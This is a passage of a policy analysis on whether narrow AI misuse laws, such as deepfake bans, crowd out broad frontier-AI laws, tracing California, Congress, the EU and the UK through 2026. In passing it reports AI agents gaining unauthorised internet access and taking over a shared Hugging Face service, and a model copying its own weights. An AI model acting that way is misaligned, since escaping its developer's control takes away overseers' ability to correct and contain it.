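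They admit that this view may be too cynical, and they give a counterexample. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had almost nothing to do with the attacks. Politicians might likewise use an AI disaster to justify a ban on superintelligence, even if a much weaker system caused the disaster.

Some writers on AI risk give the Iraq case more weight. Before the September 11 attacks, those who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein were one faction among several in the Bush administration. Afterwards they had the president's attention, because the attacks seemed to confirm their general view that hostile states and terrorists were an urgent threat. The public did not demand an invasion until officials began to argue for one. By this reasoning, a terrible act of AI misuse could strengthen the officials who worry most about AI takeover, even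 if no AI system had attempted one.

Misuse may also frighten governments more than misalignment does. If a company reports that a model copied its own weights and that staff stopped it, an official may conclude that the company has fixed the problem. Officials would see the danger of a new biological weapon or an attack on the power grid without explanation. But a government alarmed by a weapon may spend its money on countering weapons, and would still need to be persuaded that models should be tested for unintended aims.

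The anthrax letters offer evidence for both sides of this dispute, because the same attack could support a narrow response and a sweeping one when different people had a use for it. The letters led to controls on laboratories, and they also helped the case for war with Iraq. When Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq was hiding weapons, he held up a small vial to show that a small amount of anthrax could do great damage.

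Preparation therefore matters more than the type of disaster, and the supplement and those who put more weight on Iraq largely agree on this. After an AI-assisted attack, investigators who ask only how the attacker got an account will probably recommend identity checks. If they also ask what the developer knew about its model and who had tested it, they have a reason to recommend audits and incident reporting, which would also cover internal use if someone has drafted them that way. Iraq also shows the danger of having the wrong plan ready. The occupation went badly, the weapons did not exist, and many of the politicians who had supported the war were later hurt politically by that support.

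Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people respond to warnings about AI with "a collective shrug" looks weaker since the Hugging Face intrusion. Officials in Europe and the United States opened inquiries within weeks, even though nobody had misused OpenAI's agents.

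## What legislatures did after passing narrow AI laws

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a batch of narrow AI bills and vetoed the year's main broad one. A year later he signed a different broad bill. California's record could therefore suggest either that narrow laws crowd out broad ones or that they help them pass, depending on whether we stop at the veto or include the following year. To judge the effect of narrow laws in each legislature, we also need to know who opposed the broad law and what else was happening at the time.

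| Legislature | Narrow laws | Broad laws |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2024: deepfakes and content labels | 2024: SB 1047 vetoed. 2025: SB 53 signed |
| US Congress | 2025: Take It Down Act | None passed by early December 2026; several bills pending |
| European Union | 2026: ban on AI systems for intimate deepfakes | 2024: AI Act, with some duties postponed in 2026 |
| United Kingdom | 2023 and 2025: sexual deepfake offences | 2024: government promised one; no bill so far |

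### California's veto and second attempt

Newsom signed 17 AI bills within 30 days, according to his office. Most were narrow, covering subjects such as sexual deepfakes, deceptive election material, digital copies of performers and the labels that SB 942 requires.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and the state attorney general could have sued if a breach of the law caused serious harm. The bill would have applied during training, whether or not anyone misused the model.

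In his veto message, Newsom wrote that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. That complaint is more often made about narrow laws. His praise for the legislature's bills on current risks, including deepfakes, came close to suggesting that narrow laws were enough. But he also agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked a group of experts to help develop new rules.

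Lobbying explains the veto of SB 1047 at least as well as California's deepfake laws do. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress. They objected to its cost and its effect on research, and would have done so even without the deepfake laws.

The experts reported in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, that September. The new law kept the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but dropped the shutdown duty, the audits and the liability for harm. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says the technology industry's lobbying weakened the law. Winshell also says, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that late amendments narrowed the group of people the law protects for reporting dangers.

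SB 53 covers loss of control in two provisions but never defines the phrase. It treats a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. It also requires developers to report "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". SB 53 is a broad law because neither provision requires a malicious user, but the Hugging Face intrusion would not have met the reporting rule's injury condition.

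New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, their own bill regulating developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. All three states already had laws on sexual deepfakes, so having a narrow AI law does not prevent a state from passing a broader one.

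Nor does it lead to one automatically, since at least 45 states have laws on intimate deepfakes and only these three are known for frontier laws. It is tempting to compare the 45 with the remaining states, none of which has a frontier law. But there are at most five of those. If each had the same chance as the others, 3 in 45, the probability that none of the five would have a frontier law is

(42/45)⁵ ≈ 0.71

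We should expect that result about 71% of the time even if deepfake laws had no effect at all.

The reason a broad law failed is easier to see in Utah. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill did not seem to hurt Fiefia with voters. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

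### The vote against a moratorium

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025. Three days later, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. If the moratorium had survived in that form, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53.

On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Her state's music industry had backed a 2024 law against imitating singers' voices with AI, and she had worked for years on children's online safety.

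Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, tried to satisfy Blackburn by agreeing with her on a five-year version that exempted state laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. She withdrew her support a day later, saying the wording did not protect the people who most needed it.

Senator Blackburn's rejection of Senator Cruz's compromise on the moratorium on state AI laws is the best evidence that supporters of narrow laws can help broad ones. The compromise would have kept many misuse laws and blocked most others. Because Blackburn rejected it, California was still free to pass SB 53 less than three months later, although she had not been defending frontier laws. The Senate's vote to remove the moratorium is weak evidence of how many senators wanted frontier laws, because the moratorium was bound to fail once the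 compromise collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

### The executive order and its exception for children

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order after the Senate had refused to do so. Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

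The order asked officials to propose a federal law that would override state AI laws, but told them to exempt state laws on child safety. This exemption applies only to the proposal and does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state statute, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued since the week Trump signed his order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit can still affect a legislature. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on AI in high-stakes decisions with a weaker one that relies on notices. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled.

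After the moratorium failed, supporters of federal preemption changed their proposals, generally exempting laws that protect children and sometimes rules on how people use AI. These exemptions cover most misuse laws but leave state frontier laws open to preemption.

### A federal bargain

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would trade state powers for federal safety duties.

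For three years, states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at how developers build AI models. They could still regulate how people use or deploy AI, and their general laws and the right to sue under common law would remain. For example, a state could keep punishing people who post sexual deepfakes but could not require a developer to audit its training runs. This division closely matches the one between remedies for specific misuses and broad mechanisms.

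The draft would also have put federal duties on developers with over $500 million in revenue, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* sets out:

- They would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models used only inside the company.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
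- They would hire licensed outside auditors to check whether they followed the plan and whether it was good enough.

One bill proposed to protect employees from retaliation if they reported violations of federal AI law. It also contained narrow measures, including higher fines for fraud committed with AI. These narrow measures might have attracted votes for the broader whistleblower protection.

Lawyers at DLA Piper think the federal duties draw on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). State laws can therefore serve as a model for a federal law, even if it then replaces them.

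Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the draft, said it set a national standard for building models while "preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said the draft traded away child-safety, civil-rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Both overstated their case. The draft left rules on use alone, but Trahan's office said it would override parts of California's labelling law, which addresses misuse by placing duties on AI developers. In return for the states' powers, Congress would have required audits that no federal law requires now.

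The draft's opponents included the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. House Democrats who lead their party's AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Unions wanted states to stay free to protect workers, and the state lawmakers feared that companies would use its wording to challenge other laws in court. A coalition with varied interests was again defending state powers that also cover frontier laws.

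### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills, partly because a single one could have gone to as many as eight committees. Eleven of these bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena reported. The safety duties went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest federal AI proposal so far, which seems right among bills with bipartisan support.

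According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the duties grow with the size of the developer.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an auditor check compliance every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
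| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Give a licensed outside organisation access to unredacted records at any time, so it can judge whether the safety plan is adequate |

A developer in a higher tier also has the duties of the lower tiers. The money is counted over the previous three years and includes that of affiliated companies.

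The FRONTIER Act does better on the four questions than any of the misuse laws. It binds developers, can apply from the start of training, and covers a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must report loss of control, and the summary does not limit this to cases where someone is hurt, whereas California does. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the July intrusion. Developers might still not have to report incidents that fall short of loss of control, such as the agents' first unauthorised internet access in May.

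The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend or restrict a model's development or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. But the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. On 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a shared service, but the situation probably fell far short of that threshold. An outside organisation with access to OpenAI's records would have had a better chance of spotting the problem, though it could not have ordered a stop.

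The bill also narrowed the preemption clause. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at the existing frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, despite the word "new". State rules for users and deployers would remain in force, as would laws protecting minors.

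In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the improvement but objected to the bill's preemption. The group also pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

### What the summer's incidents changed

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, two days before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted a supporter of the bill who called the intrusion "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill's main ideas were already in the June draft, so the incident can explain some of the later support for the ideas but not where they came from.

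The AI Kill Switch Act looks more like a response. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. A company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

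Yet the bill might not have applied to the intrusion. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was running a structured test and had never offered its research prototype to anyone. Even a bill with a purpose as broad as shutting down AI systems can leave out internal use.

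Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act is similarly weak on internal use. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Warner introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed its role, so his staff had presumably written it beforehand.

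### The election and the November rewrite

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones, which the earlier version would have barred.

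Suppose Congress requires AI developers to have an audit every year, and California later requires one every three months. If the federal law is a ceiling, developers in California need only the annual audit. If it is a floor, they must also follow California's stricter rule, and developers in states with weaker rules or none must still have the annual audit.

A federal floor can be hard to apply when state and federal laws are strict in different ways. If a state requires reports within 24 hours but covers fewer incidents than federal law does, a court would have to decide which law is more protective.

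The change to the FRONTIER Act matters because California wants to go further. On 18 November, the state's government recommended new legislation with safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The July version of the act could have blocked much of this, but the rewritten version would allow it if the state's rules were stronger than the federal ones.

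According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan is also adding duties to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. This happens inside the developer, where misuse laws rarely apply. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She had not published the full text by 29 November.

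The election is the most likely cause of the rewrite, since Democrats no longer need to give up as much to get a bill through the House. Voters' concern about AI probably helped. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so much of that concern may have been about electricity bills and land rather than loss of control.

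Technology companies still want a single standard. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argues that differing state rules cost small businesses the most and may drive some services out of a state. This is a good argument about rules for ordinary AI products, but it is weaker for frontier laws, because few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and New York has already brought its law close to California's.

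### What could pass next

Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act to pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a single package that could reach the House floor in December. Trahan's text is unpublished and her co-author is unconvinced, so the FRONTIER Act looks more likely to start again in the new Congress.

Democrats will then control the agenda, but they cannot pass a contested law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house. With every member voting, that means 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.

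Several people who will shape these bills have worked on AI laws before. In January, Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership, and Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will take a seat in the House. Wiener proposes federal safety standards that independent bodies would verify. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and says he would reject a federal ceiling on state rules.

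Congress is also gaining some capacity to work on AI. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has more than two dozen House members from both parties and plans to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen. A special committee on AI is less certain. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one in November to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Semafor reporting that Lau and colleagues cite. Such rivalry could delay a broad law even if Congress has passed many deepfake laws.

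Preemption may return in other forms. Blackburn, who brought down the moratorium, has since proposed a bill that would end differences between state AI rules. The bill would also require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. In 2025 she evidently objected to giving up state protections without a federal replacement, and she may accept a deal that protects users well but barely addresses loss of control.

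### The European Union

The EU passed a broad law first, the AI Act of 2024, which includes duties on the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026 it amended the act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which added a ban on AI systems for making intimate deepfakes and postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or running safety equipment in machines. Most of the requirements for these systems were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the start date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

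The ban cannot have been the original reason for the delay, although together they look like the bargain that people who worry about crowding out have in mind, in which politicians get a popular ban and companies get a delay. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the outcry over Grok's sexualised pictures in January 2026 made a ban urgent. The more likely causes are that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and that governments and industry were worried about Europe's competitiveness.

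The ban could still have made the delay easier to pass. A member of the European Parliament who disliked postponing safeguards could tell voters that the same package protected women and children. The Parliament never voted on a final text that contained the delay but not the ban, so we can't tell how many votes the ban gained.

The delay also barely changed the rules on loss of control. The Article 55 duties on the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them or the AI Office's power to enforce them. Any gap in how the rules cover unreleased prototypes predates the deepfake ban.

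### The United Kingdom

Britain is the best candidate for a case of narrow AI laws crowding out broad ones, because it has passed several narrow laws and no broad one. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes, and a 2025 law made it a crime to create them. When ministers brought the 2025 offence into force after the outcry over Grok, they said they would also use a policing bill to ban nudification tools.

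The UK has not passed a law on frontier AI. Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the commitment in its first legislative programme but never published a bill, and a government update on AI policy in September 2026 did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

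The timing does not fit crowding out very well. Parliament had already made it a crime to share deepfakes when Labour promised the frontier bill, so that law did not prevent the promise. Ministers had reportedly put the bill off by February 2025, months before Parliament made it a crime to create deepfakes. They reportedly wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed strict regulation, and were afraid of driving AI companies away. A long dispute over whether AI developers may train on copyrighted work also took up time.

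Deepfake offences may have helped keep the frontier bill off the agenda since then. When MPs demanded action over Grok in January 2026, ministers had an offence ready to bring into force. Without one, they might have had to consider a wider bill. But that bill would probably have dealt with chatbots and images, and might still have left frontier safety for another year.

Britain's AISI already tests frontier models, which partly substitutes for a frontier law, though developers take part voluntarily. A minister who wants to avoid such a law can point to this testing, which is much more relevant to loss of control than a deepfake law is. If anything has made a British frontier law seem less necessary, it is probably the testing rather than a deepfake law.

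### How much four records can tell us

Four legislatures are far too few to detect a moderate effect. Suppose we could assign narrow laws to legislatures at random and then compare how many in each group passed a broad law. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the chance that a legislature passes a broad law if it has not passed a narrow one, and p₂ is the chance if it has. The 7.84 comes from the usual statistical standards of an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

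If a narrow law lowers the chance from 30% to 24%, we would need

7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1824) / 0.0036 ≈ 855

legislatures in each group. If it lowers the chance from 30% to zero, about 18 in each would do. Real legislatures choose their own laws, which makes the problem harder still. The records can refute the claim that a narrow law always blocks a broad one, since California, New York and Illinois are counterexamples. They can't tell a six-point effect from none.

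The count is therefore less informative than what people said and did. If misuse laws made politicians feel they had dealt with AI, we would expect some to say so when opposing broad laws. Clear statements of that kind are hard to find. Newsom's veto message comes closest, but it is ambiguous. Opponents have mostly talked about innovation, competition with China and the cost of differing state rules.

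Some evidence suggests that narrow AI laws leave much of the demand for regulation unmet. In September 2026, 16 months after the Take It Down Act became law, Representative Sam Liccardo of California said, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet." The House had passed the Act by a huge majority, so he evidently did not consider it a serious AI bill. Voters don't seem satisfied either. In an early 2026 survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The figure might have been higher without the Take It Down Act, but many people clearly still wanted more regulation.

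This fits the carbon tax experiments, in which an easier policy reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. Legislators seem to have treated deepfakes as a sexual abuse and child protection issue, and frontier models as a national security issue. If so, a deepfake law gives them little reason to drop audits. A narrow law closer to frontier safety, such as a duty to filter requests about weapons, could reduce support for audits more, but none of the four legislatures has tested this.

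A preemption deal is a more serious danger, partly because it can give supporters of narrow laws less reason to ally with supporters of other AI laws. In 2025 the moratorium threatened laws on voices, children and frontier models together, so people who cared about any of them had a reason to vote against it. An exemption for children's laws removes that reason for the people who care about those laws.

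So far, exemptions have not split the opposition. Unions and the Tech Oversight Project rejected the June draft even though it exempted rules on use. Fiefia, who signed the state lawmakers' letter against it, would be content for states to handle deepfakes, fraud and children's safety and for Congress to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI".

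His division makes sense only if Congress does its part. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would take some powers from states but subject developers to federal audits. If Congress passed only the preemption clause, states could still punish people who make deepfakes, but nobody could require an audit of a model that a developer uses internally.
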